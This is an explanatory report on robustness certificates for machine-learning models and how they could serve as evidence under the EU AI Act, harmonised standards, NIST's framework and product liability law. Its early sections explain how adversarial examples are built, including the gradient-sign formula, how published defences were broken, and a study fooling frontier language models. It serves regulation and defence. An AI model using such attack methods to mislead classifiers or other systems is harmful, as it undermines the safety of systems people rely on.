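# Certified robustness as evidence in AI standards, audits and regulation

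## What a robustness certificate is and why a regulator might want one

A robustness certificate is a mathematical or statistical guarantee that a machine-learning model's output stays acceptable when its input changes within a stated set. The textbook example is for an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures. A certificate for one picture might establish that its label stays the same as long as no colour value changes by more than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, list 39 methods for checking such claims, the earliest from 2010. More recently, lawmakers, above all in the European Union, have begun to require that certain AI systems be robust, without specifying what evidence should demonstrate it. Whether a certificate can serve as that evidence is both a mathematical and a legal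 question.

### How a small change flips an answer

The demand for guarantees comes from models' vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph of a panda that Google's image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly. They moved its colour values up or down by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The altered photograph still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

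The direction of each step does the damage. Goodfellow and his co-authors computed the perturbation η as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the error that training drives down, and ε the size of the step. In words: for every colour value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, then move it that way by ε. To see why such tiny steps matter, take a much simpler model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With n input values and weights of average size m, steps that all follow the signs of the weights shift the total by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, so steps of 0.007 shift the total by roughly a thousand times the average weight.

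Random steps of the same size mostly cancel out, so adding noise is a poor test of robustness. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training it on randomly perturbed digits barely changed the error rate (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise), while training it on adversarial images cut the rate to 17.9%. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail against a small directed change. Better models still have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used decade-old attack techniques to fool GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2.

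### What a test leaves open

The obvious way to measure robustness is to attack the model. A developer runs an attack program on each test image and counts the images for which it finds no misleading change. The resulting figure measures empirical robustness, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, state its limit plainly: the most anyone can conclude is that one particular attack came up empty. A certificate establishes that no misleading change exists anywhere in the stated set. Since it makes no reference to how an attacker searches, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, point out. (Some certificates are proofs in the strict sense. Others rest on sampling and hold with a stated confidence, 99.9% for example.)

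This distinction matters in practice because, for several years, good test results usually did not hold up. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Each defence had been evaluated by its own authors. Standard attacks follow the gradient, as in the panda example, and seven of the nine defences turned out to work by making the gradient useless. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. Using attacks that worked around this problem, Athalye and his co-authors defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, while staying within the limits on the attacker that each paper had set. When tested on their own, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy.

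Testing improved somewhat after these failures, as researchers began to use adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the specific defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though the developers had tried to test them this way. Adversarial training, the method that helped with the digits above, was among the nine defences from 2018, and the attacks that year did not contradict what Madry and colleagues had claimed for their version of it. However, nobody could have identified it as the survivor from the test reports alone.

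A regulator approves a product on one date, but the product stays in use for years, and an attacker can later choose a method using everything published since. The developer often chooses the attacks in the test report. As Athalye and colleagues observe, an attacker needs only one success, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, and a list of failed attacks cannot show that. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for use under the EU's AI Act, argues that much of what companies now submit documents their process and makes no refutable claim about the system's behaviour. A certificate does make such a claim, which an outside body can test by repeating the published sampling procedure. The paper is advocating its own method, but this argument seems right within its limits.

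A certificate covers only the stated set of changes, so one for small changes to pixel values gives no protection against rotating the image. It also guarantees only that the label will not change, not that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a classifier that returns the same class for every input. This classifier is certified everywhere but is useless. More worryingly, an image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, in which case the guarantee protects the wrong answer.

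### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The certified radius of an input is the largest perturbation size for which the guarantee holds. For a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line, this radius is the distance from the input to the line, because no smaller perturbation can cross it. A neural network's decision boundary is too complex to calculate this distance exactly, so most tools compute a distance that is certainly safe but probably shorter than the true radius.

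Certified accuracy is the share of inputs in a test set that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a stated perturbation size. Requiring both conditions prevents a classifier that is robust but usually wrong from scoring well. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and the tool certifies 60 of those 90 at the stated size, its certified accuracy is 60%.

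| Outcome for the 100 test images | Number |
|---|---|
| Right label, with a certificate | 60 |
| Right label, no certificate | 30 |
| Wrong label | 10 |
| Ordinary accuracy (60 + 30) | 90% |
| Certified accuracy | 60% |

For each of the 30 images in the second row, either a misleading change exists, or none exists and the tool failed to prove it. An attack can reduce this uncertainty. If it finds misleading changes for 12 of the 30, the share of images on which the model is both right and robust lies between 60% and 78%. In general, attacks overestimate robustness and certificates underestimate it, so the true value lies between the two estimates.

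The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy varies widely between networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed each colour value to change by up to two steps out of 255. Ordinary accuracy was 79.21%, accuracy under a strong suite of attacks was 68.39%, and certified accuracy was 65.08%. An earlier network in the same study, trained to withstand attacks but not to be easy to verify, had higher ordinary accuracy (88.67%) and higher accuracy under attack (72.41%). Its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verification tool failed on each of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. The absence of a certificate is therefore weak evidence of fragility. A rule that rewards certified accuracy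 would also push developers towards networks that are easy to verify, which in this comparison loses more than nine points of ordinary accuracy.

A certified accuracy also means little without its perturbation size. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at size 0.5, 37% at size 1.0 and 12% at size 3.0, choosing the best model for each size. A change of size 1.0 could alter a single pixel by the full 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. Cohen and colleagues' figures rest on sampling, while *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used strict proofs and reached 41.2% at size 36/255 (about 0.14), with a model whose ordinary accuracy was 57.0%. A model trained for size 1.0 in the same paper reached 22.4%.

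How to read these numbers depends on whether the verifier, the program that issues certificates, is sound and complete. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false claim proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim as true or false. In the table, an unsound verifier would wrongly put images in the first row, and an incomplete one would leave images in the second row that belong in the first. Meng and colleagues explain that exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow, so a tool cannot in general be sound, complete and quick. Recent tools mostly give up completeness. A regulator should welcome that choice, because an incomplete verifier only denies the developer credit for robustness the model has, whereas an unsound one leaves the public without protection it has been promised.

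### Two things called a certificate

A robustness certificate is a statement about a mathematical function and a set of inputs. It has no signatory, and in principle anyone who has the model and a suitable verifier can check it. In law and commerce, by contrast, a certificate is a document that somebody signs and answers for. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) defines certification as a third-party auditor's assurance that a product, service or process fulfils given requirements.

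A research group can compute robustness certificates for a model that no official body has examined. A company can also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, without any guarantee about any model. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that the ISO certificate does not amount to compliance with the AI Act, because the certificate concerns the organisation's management and the Act requires an assessment of the product.

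Texts that address both audiences easily confuse the two meanings. *Bounding the Black Box* offers a "certificate" about a model's failure rate to bodies that certify products in the legal sense, and a hurried reader may miss the difference. Cullen and colleagues worry about this confusion more than about any technical flaw. They argue that the word "certified" suggests a blanket improvement in security, and that a company that believes it has one may drop its other precautions. It is safest to use "robustness certificate" only for the mathematics and "certification" only for a body's formal statement.

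### From a guarantee to a legal finding

A mathematical certificate of robustness would have to fit into a system of regulations, standards and conformity assessment. A regulation is binding law and tends to state its technical goals in general terms, such as an "appropriate level" of robustness. A standard is a voluntary technical specification that fills in the details, including performance levels, test methods and definitions. In the EU, a harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and accepted. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that when a provider follows a harmonised standard, the product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before sale, that a product meets those requirements. Depending on the product,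 either the provider or an outside body carries it out.

An audit is any systematic check of evidence against stated criteria. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from testing. Tests produce observations about how a system behaves under particular conditions, while an auditor judges whether the evidence is good enough for the conclusion that someone wants to draw. A robustness certificate is a piece of evidence, so an auditor still has to judge whether it supports that conclusion.

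Suppose the maker of a chest X-ray classifier submits the 60% figure from the table. Four conditions must all hold before the figure proves anything legally relevant.

1. The claim must match the requirement. The certificate covers small changes to pixel values. If the requirement concerns what happens when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, which alters the whole look of the image, the certificate is beside the point. Even the legal heading can be wrong. According to Nolte and colleagues, the AI Act's robustness duty addresses errors that arise unintentionally, while deliberate manipulation falls under its cybersecurity duty, so a guarantee against adversarial examples may belong mainly to the latter.

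2. The proof must be valid. Soundness on paper does not ensure soundness in code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certification programs were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit, partly because they relied on approximations that do not guarantee a correct bound.

3. The proof must be about the system in use. Verifiers analyse a model with fixed parameters, whereas the law mostly regulates whole systems, which for an X-ray product would include the scanner's software, the steps that resize and rescale the image, and later updates. Owotogbe and colleagues note that evidence can also go out of date once the model, the incoming data or the conditions of use change.

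4. The level reached must be enough. Nothing in the mathematics settles whether 60% at two steps out of 255 is acceptable for reading X-rays, or whether the other 40 images matter more than the 60. Somebody with the authority to do so has to set the pass mark.

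## What the law asks for and where a certificate could count

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to produce evidence at several points. It does not mention robustness certificates, but a certificate could serve as evidence at most of these points, as a slightly different kind of document each time.

The relevant duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, border control and biometric identification. The second covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, if the applicable law requires an outside assessment. The chest X-ray classifier from the last section is a medical device, so it belongs to the second group. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its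 own name, must meet these duties.

The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the technical standards were late. Designs already on the market by then mostly stay outside the duties until the provider changes them significantly. A provider who retrains an older model to get a better certificate may therefore bring it under the Act.

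### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 of the Act requires robustness. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, a page in an online edition of the Act, sets out the article's five paragraphs with the new dates.

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. A provider could file a certified accuracy as a measurement of the level reached, although the Act contains no figure to compare it with. Consistency is harder to show, because a certificate applies to a model with fixed parameters. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent", and suggest that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistency. On that reading, the provider would need to recompute certified accuracy after every update and file the whole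 series, not just the certificate from the day of approval.

Paragraph 2 directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it places no duty on providers. Certified accuracy is an obvious candidate for such a benchmark.

Under paragraph 3, the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which commissions the technical standards for the Act, uses "accuracy" broadly to mean the system's capability to perform its task, with statistical accuracy as one of several possible metrics. A provider could therefore declare certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy. Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can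 expect. Either way, the provider has to state the perturbation size beside the number.

Paragraph 4 sets out the robustness duty itself, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, which suggests a use for certificates while the system is running. The X-ray product could try to certify each incoming image and send those it can't certify to a radiologist. This would catch images close to a decision boundary but miss an image so badly distorted that it falls well inside the wrong class. Paragraph 4 also covers systems that keep learning after sale, whose outputs may bias their later inputs. Certificates offer little there, since the next update replaces the model that the provider certified.

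Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists five AI-specific problems: data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws", a term Nolte and colleagues find vague. A robustness certificate addresses only adversarial examples. The paragraph also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, and a certificate bears on prevention.

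### Accident and attack

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks. But Nolte and colleagues read the Act as covering accidents in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5.

They support this reading with the Act's history. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, on which the Act builds, put resistance to attack under "technical robustness", and so did a Commission white paper in 2020. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. The split between robustness and cybersecurity is not entirely clean, because Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, still describes technical robustness as including resistance to attempts to alter a system's use. Nolte and colleagues treat this as a leftover from the guidelines. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, to which the AI Act refers, also defines cyber threats so broadly that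 they include accidents. But recitals are not binding, and the people writing the standards have adopted the split, so a provider can safely plan on it. The Commission has requested robustness specifications covering paragraph 4 and separate cybersecurity specifications covering paragraph 5, and the draft cybersecurity standard deals with adversarial examples.

Which paragraph a certificate fits depends on the changes it covers. A proof that no change of up to two steps flips the label holds for sensor noise as well as for an attack, as long as the noise never exceeds two steps anywhere. But accidental changes, such as those caused by a new scanner or a wrongly set exposure, rarely stay that small. For paragraph 4, the provider needs a perturbation set that describes the accident, such as every rotation up to ten degrees or every brightness change up to a fifth. Another option is a bound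 on the share of disturbed images that the model gets wrong, which requires knowing how often each disturbance occurs in practice.

Such a bound does not help under paragraph 5, because an attacker will look for the rare image on which the model fails. Evidence of robustness to attack has to cover every change in the set. Certificates that rest on sampling can still qualify. In Cohen et al.'s randomized smoothing, the guarantee covers every change within the radius, although sampling introduces a small chance that the guarantee is false.

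| Evidence | Paragraph 4 (accidents) | Paragraph 5 (attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for every small pixel change | Only for disturbances that stay within the set | Yes, for adversarial examples of that size |
| Guarantee for every rotation or brightness change in a stated range | Yes, if the range matches the conditions of use | Only for attackers limited to those changes |
| Bound on the share of randomly disturbed inputs that fail | Yes, if the disturbances are realistic | No |

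The law requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for accidents is stricter. They reason that a provider can mostly control faults in its own system but cannot control criminals. This explanation is less convincing for a hospital's choice of scanner than for software bugs. The usual certificate covers small pixel changes, so it fits best under the paragraph on attacks, which demands less.

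Neither paragraph requires a certificate. Providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which, according to the Commission's request, need not include research that is still experimental or technologically immature. Certificates for large models would probably not count as state of the art today. If certificates become normal practice for small image classifiers, for example, a provider without one might have to explain why.

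The 2026 amendment also spells out a second way to meet the cybersecurity duty. A high-risk system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Someone still has to show that the system reaches the required level, but the evidence goes in a different file. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices, so the X-ray provider cannot use this route.

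### Risk management and the technical file

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider identifies risks, takes measures against them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. As part of this process, the provider must test the product against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the product's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

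A certificate could count as a test result under this provision. The words "prior defined" mean that a provider has to fix the perturbation size, the metric and the pass mark before running the verifier. A provider that computes certified accuracy at ten sizes and reports only the best result has not met the condition, even if every proof is sound. Statistical evidence also fits the term "probabilistic thresholds" well, since a bound on a failure rate can be compared directly with such a threshold.

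It is unclear whether a mathematical proof counts as "testing". In its request, the Commission asked for standards that include methods of "verification, validation and testing", which suggests that the drafters may accept both proofs and tests. A cautious provider would file attack results with the certificate. This is also technically useful, because the system's true robustness lies between the two figures.

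A certificate can also partly support the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a certified accuracy of 60% measures neither. It does not show how often people will alter X-rays, or whether the altered ones will be those with tumours.

All this evidence ends up in the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV prescribes. The file must describe the validation and testing procedures and the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. A robustness certificate has no signatory of its own. Once it is in a signed test report, somebody answers for it. Annex IV contains three other natural places for a certificate:

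- The file must describe the cybersecurity measures in place. A certificate against adversarial examples, together with the training method that made it possible, belongs there.
- The provider must explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for this particular system. Here it would have to defend the perturbation set, which is probably the hardest passage to write.
- The provider must list the harmonised standards it has applied and, where it has applied none, describe in detail how it meets the requirements. Without a robustness standard, a certificate could form part of that description.

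The 2026 amendment lets small firms and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" file some of this on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The Commission has not yet drawn up the form, and how much detail these companies give assessors about perturbation sets and verifiers will depend partly on its layout.

### What a standard would add

Under Article 40, a system is presumed to conform if it meets a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to any authority that doubts the system conforms. A certificate alone does not create this presumption, however strong the proof. It could count towards the presumption only if a cited standard accepted certificates as a way to meet one of its clauses. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers proofs of neural network properties, but meeting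 it does not create the presumption.

So far the presumption covers the company's procedures, not the product's robustness. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October through a Commission decision in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a practical framework for AI governance. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written testing procedures, among much else, so a company with a sound test procedure can benefit from the presumption even if its classifier fails the tests.

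The next standard, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity. The draft went out for public comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date shown in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry that includes the draft's opening pages. The entry lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. The Commission must then review the standard before citing it, which took about three months for EN 18286. If both timings hold, prEN 18282 would carry a presumption of conformity from roughly April 2027, well before the first high-risk duties apply, but that schedule is optimistic given the earlier delay.

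Providers appear to be allowed, but not expected, to use certificates under the current draft. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, which is very close to what a robustness certificate rules out. Its table of contents lists clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria, but no heading concerns formal proof. The draft has no normative references, so it does not make any other standard compulsory, including ISO/IEC 24029-2. Its introduction warns that the document provides no guarantee against all possible attacks. A provider could still use a certificate as evidence for a preventive measure. The draft also lets providers substitute other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in the technical file, and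 a certificate could be one of those substitutes.

Robustness and accuracy are much further behind. In May 2025, the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body, listed a plan to cover both in one document, prEN 18229-2. DIN now lists them as separate projects, prEN 18229-5 for robustness and prEN 18229-4 for accuracy. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, and neither entry has a date for a draft. The old number can mislead anyone looking it up, because DIN still titles prEN 18229-2 "Accuracy and robustness" although its abstract concerns transparency. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded standards project, gives the title as "Transparency" on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page.

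DIN's current entry for the sister project, Part 2, lists a start date of September 2025 and a German draft edition dated January 2027, sixteen months later. At that pace, a robustness draft would appear around December 2027, the month the first duties begin. The drafters may move faster, since they can reuse work from the earlier combined document. The Commission wanted all the standards by August 2025, and its request for them expires on 28 February 2027, so it will almost certainly have to extend or replace the request. Many providers will probably have to show robustness under paragraph 4 with no standard to follow. A well-argued certificate is most likely to be useful during that period, though its reception will also be hardest to predict then.

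### Who assesses the system

Article 43 determines who examines the evidence before sale. For most uses in Annex III, the provider examines it itself through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality system and technical file against the Act, then declares conformity. A notified body assesses other systems. This is an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for such assessments.

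| System | Who assesses it before sale | Article 15 duties from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing, migration, justice, critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
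| Medical devices, toys, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law prescribes | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, cars, aircraft and other products in Section B of Annex I | Whoever the product law prescribes | Only through the product law |

For the systems in the first row, nobody outside the provider has to read a certificate before the product goes on sale. An authority may demand it later, but until then only the provider has judged whether the perturbation set made sense. This weakens the case for certificates in the category where the Act covers the most varied uses.

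While standards are missing, more of the systems in the next rows go to outside assessors. A provider of biometric systems can avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards, and there are none yet for Article 15. Some product laws give manufacturers a similar option, but the 2026 text allows it only if they have applied standards, or the Commission's substitute "common specifications", covering all the Act's core requirements for high-risk systems. The assessors have no agreed way to measure robustness and may welcome evidence with a definite mathematical meaning.

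The X-ray classifier goes to a notified body under the Medical Device Regulation, and that body would check compliance with Article 15 as part of its normal assessment. Under the amendment, bodies already designated for medical devices can do this if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. By August 2027 the Commission is also to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit for products whose own law already protects people equally well. If those requirements include parts of Article 15, the medical rules will determine what a certificate has to show.

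Machinery moved to the last row of the table in 2026. The Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

### The voluntary route in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 15. The nearest equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023 for voluntary use. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation shows that its system is valid and reliable, documents how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development, and evaluates security and resilience. NIST divides these topics much as the EU does. It discusses robustness, meaning the ability to maintain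 performance under varied circumstances, together with reliability, and treats adversarial examples as a security concern.

A certificate would fit easily into NIST's framework as a documented measurement, but it would have no particular consequence. The framework deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST does not approve systems, and following its advice creates no presumption that a product meets any legal requirement.

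State law can give companies some legal protection for following NIST's framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. It also protects companies that find a violation through adversarial testing. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first enacted, offered a comparable defence to companies that followed NIST's framework and fixed the problem, but legislators postponed the act before it took effect.

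These defences depend on how a company works. The Texas law mostly prohibits intentional misuse, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, so disputes would seldom be about a model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. A certificate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a defence. The EU's presumption is stronger because a harmonised standard has to specify how a provider meets a particular requirement, and a public authority has to check that the standard does so.

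### In a liability case

Certificates may also matter after an AI system has caused harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a year before the first high-risk duties. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A patient whose tumour the X-ray classifier missed could therefore sue under the directive, but an applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejected would need another legal basis for a claim.

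The patient would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Courts must presume a defect, however, in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order.
- The patient shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

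A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the missing element is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A certificate is most obviously useful for rebuttal. If the patient argues that the classifier breached Article 15 because tiny changes to an image could flip its answer, the manufacturer can produce a proof that no change up to a stated size could do so for images like this one. Article 15 does not bind makers of medical devices until August 2028, so until then the patient would have to rely on medical device law or on one of the other presumptions.

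Compliance does not by itself protect a manufacturer from liability. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider safety requirements when judging whether a product is defective, but the AI Act's presumption of conformity does not bind them. Weak protection against attacks can be expensive for the manufacturer, because if the product was defective, a third party's contribution to the harm, such as a criminal altering an image, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

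Certification can also count against the manufacturer. If the manufacturer still has the patient's image and certifies the model's output on it, the proof may show that no small disturbance could have changed the answer. The model would then have been wrong on every slightly altered version of the image too, which hardly helps the manufacturer. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order disclosure of the certification records, while protecting trade secrets. Those records would include the 40 test images in 100 that did not count towards certified accuracy. A failed certification is weak evidence of fragility, as the Melis comparison showed, but the manufacturer would have to explain this to a judge.

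Most EU states also allow a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. Researchers have published on adversarial examples since 2013, so a manufacturer can hardly claim that the weakness was unknowable.

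## Stating the claim: which inputs, which changes, which behaviour

Nobody can prove or refute the claim "this system is robust", because it doesn't specify which inputs, which changes to them or which behaviour it covers. The provider has to specify these before anyone runs a verifier. Two providers with the same model could file quite different claims, both with sound proofs, and only one might matter to the system's users.

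### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into two questions: which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what"), and which changes it has to withstand ("robustness to what").

Deciding what has to stay stable is difficult because some errors are worse than others. For example, a video filter for children should block everything harmful even if it also blocks some harmless videos, while a shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector that catches most thieves. A certificate can reflect such preferences. The usual certificate rules out any change of label, but the provider of the X-ray classifier could instead prove only that no small change to the image turns "tumour" into "healthy". That claim is weaker and so easier to prove, and it covers the more dangerous error.

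Tamponi and colleagues identify the relevant changes by looking at three "drivers": the use case, the data and the model. The use case includes the task and the conditions in which the system will run. The type of data determines what counts as a change. Images can be altered by noise, blur and bad weather, and texts by typos and rewording. Models also differ in which changes affect them.

Two published medical classifiers, both convolutional neural networks that detect disease in images, illustrate why a robustness claim should state which input changes it covers. One study tested a kidney cancer classifier with six attack methods, most of which make small calculated changes to the image. Another trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. A certificate for small pixel changes would be directly relevant to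 the kidney study but nearly irrelevant to the tuberculosis study, because X-rays of different patients differ by more than small pixel changes.

Tamponi and colleagues treat each choice of threat as suited to its setting, but it isn't obvious why an attacker would prefer kidney tissue to chest X-rays. The choices may reflect what each research group wanted to study. A provider is just as free to choose, and has a commercial reason to pick threats its model handles well. Tamponi and colleagues propose that standards list the relevant changes for each field of use. An assessor could then compare a provider's perturbation set with the list.

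### The ISO/IEC method

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, gives the most detailed official method for stating such claims. Part 1, an overview of methods, became a European technical report in December 2023. Part 2 had not become a European standard when Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025.

Under Part 2, the developer describes the network as a mathematical function, defines the requirement mathematically, and then applies a formal method, which yields a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. To define the requirement, the developer first needs a domain, the set of inputs the network is for, which must be specified by clearly defined attributes. For a system that captures faces, these attributes might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% of the face being visible.

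The developer then chooses among four properties. Part 2 defines them, and ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025), on statistical methods, explains them further.

| Property | What it describes | Example for a car that reads traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the input changes | A stop sign keeps its label when the picture is slightly tilted |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when the input changes | The estimated distance to the sign shifts by at most half a metre |
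| Relevance | How much each part of the input influences the output | The label depends on the sign and not on the tree behind it |
| Reachability | Whether a system acting in its environment can get into a given set of states | The car never enters the junction without stopping |

A robustness certificate usually proves stability. Sensitivity suits networks that output a number, where some variation is normal and the question is how much. (A note in the published Part 2 seems to get this backwards, describing a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft describes it correctly.) Relevance is the hardest to turn into a guarantee, because a person has to judge whether the influences make sense, and the draft of Part 3 warns that this judgement is subjective and hard to generalise from one input to the next. Reachability matters most for safety,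 but it concerns a whole sequence of decisions and the environment's response to them, so it also requires a model of the environment.

A stability criterion, the rule for deciding whether the property holds, must define at least three things:

- the domain of inputs on which the developer checks it
- the range of possible outputs
- the stability property expected

The property also has to hold across the whole of that domain, whereas a test score covers only a set of examples. It can be closed, such as "does the label stay the same under every change up to this size?", or open, such as "what is the largest change that leaves the label the same?" A certificate at a fixed perturbation size answers the closed question, and a certified radius answers the open one. ISO/IEC allows developers to compare networks by this criterion only if the task, domain and objective are the same. Under that rule,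 nobody could rank two suppliers by certified accuracy if the suppliers had used different perturbation sizes.

### Local and global claims

A local claim is about one input and those near it. In ISO/IEC's example, the network correctly labels a photograph as a car, and the claim is that it gives the same label to every rotation of the photograph by up to 5 degrees. The claim covers infinitely many angles, so testing cannot prove it, and a proof of it does not apply to other photographs. Certified accuracy is a count of local claims that hold, and extending it to unchecked inputs takes a further statistical argument.

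A global claim covers all possible inputs. ISO/IEC's example is systems that prevent aircraft collisions, where each input has a physical meaning and an engineer can state its valid range. Nobody can define the set of "all valid photographs of cars" this way, because a single pixel has no such meaning.

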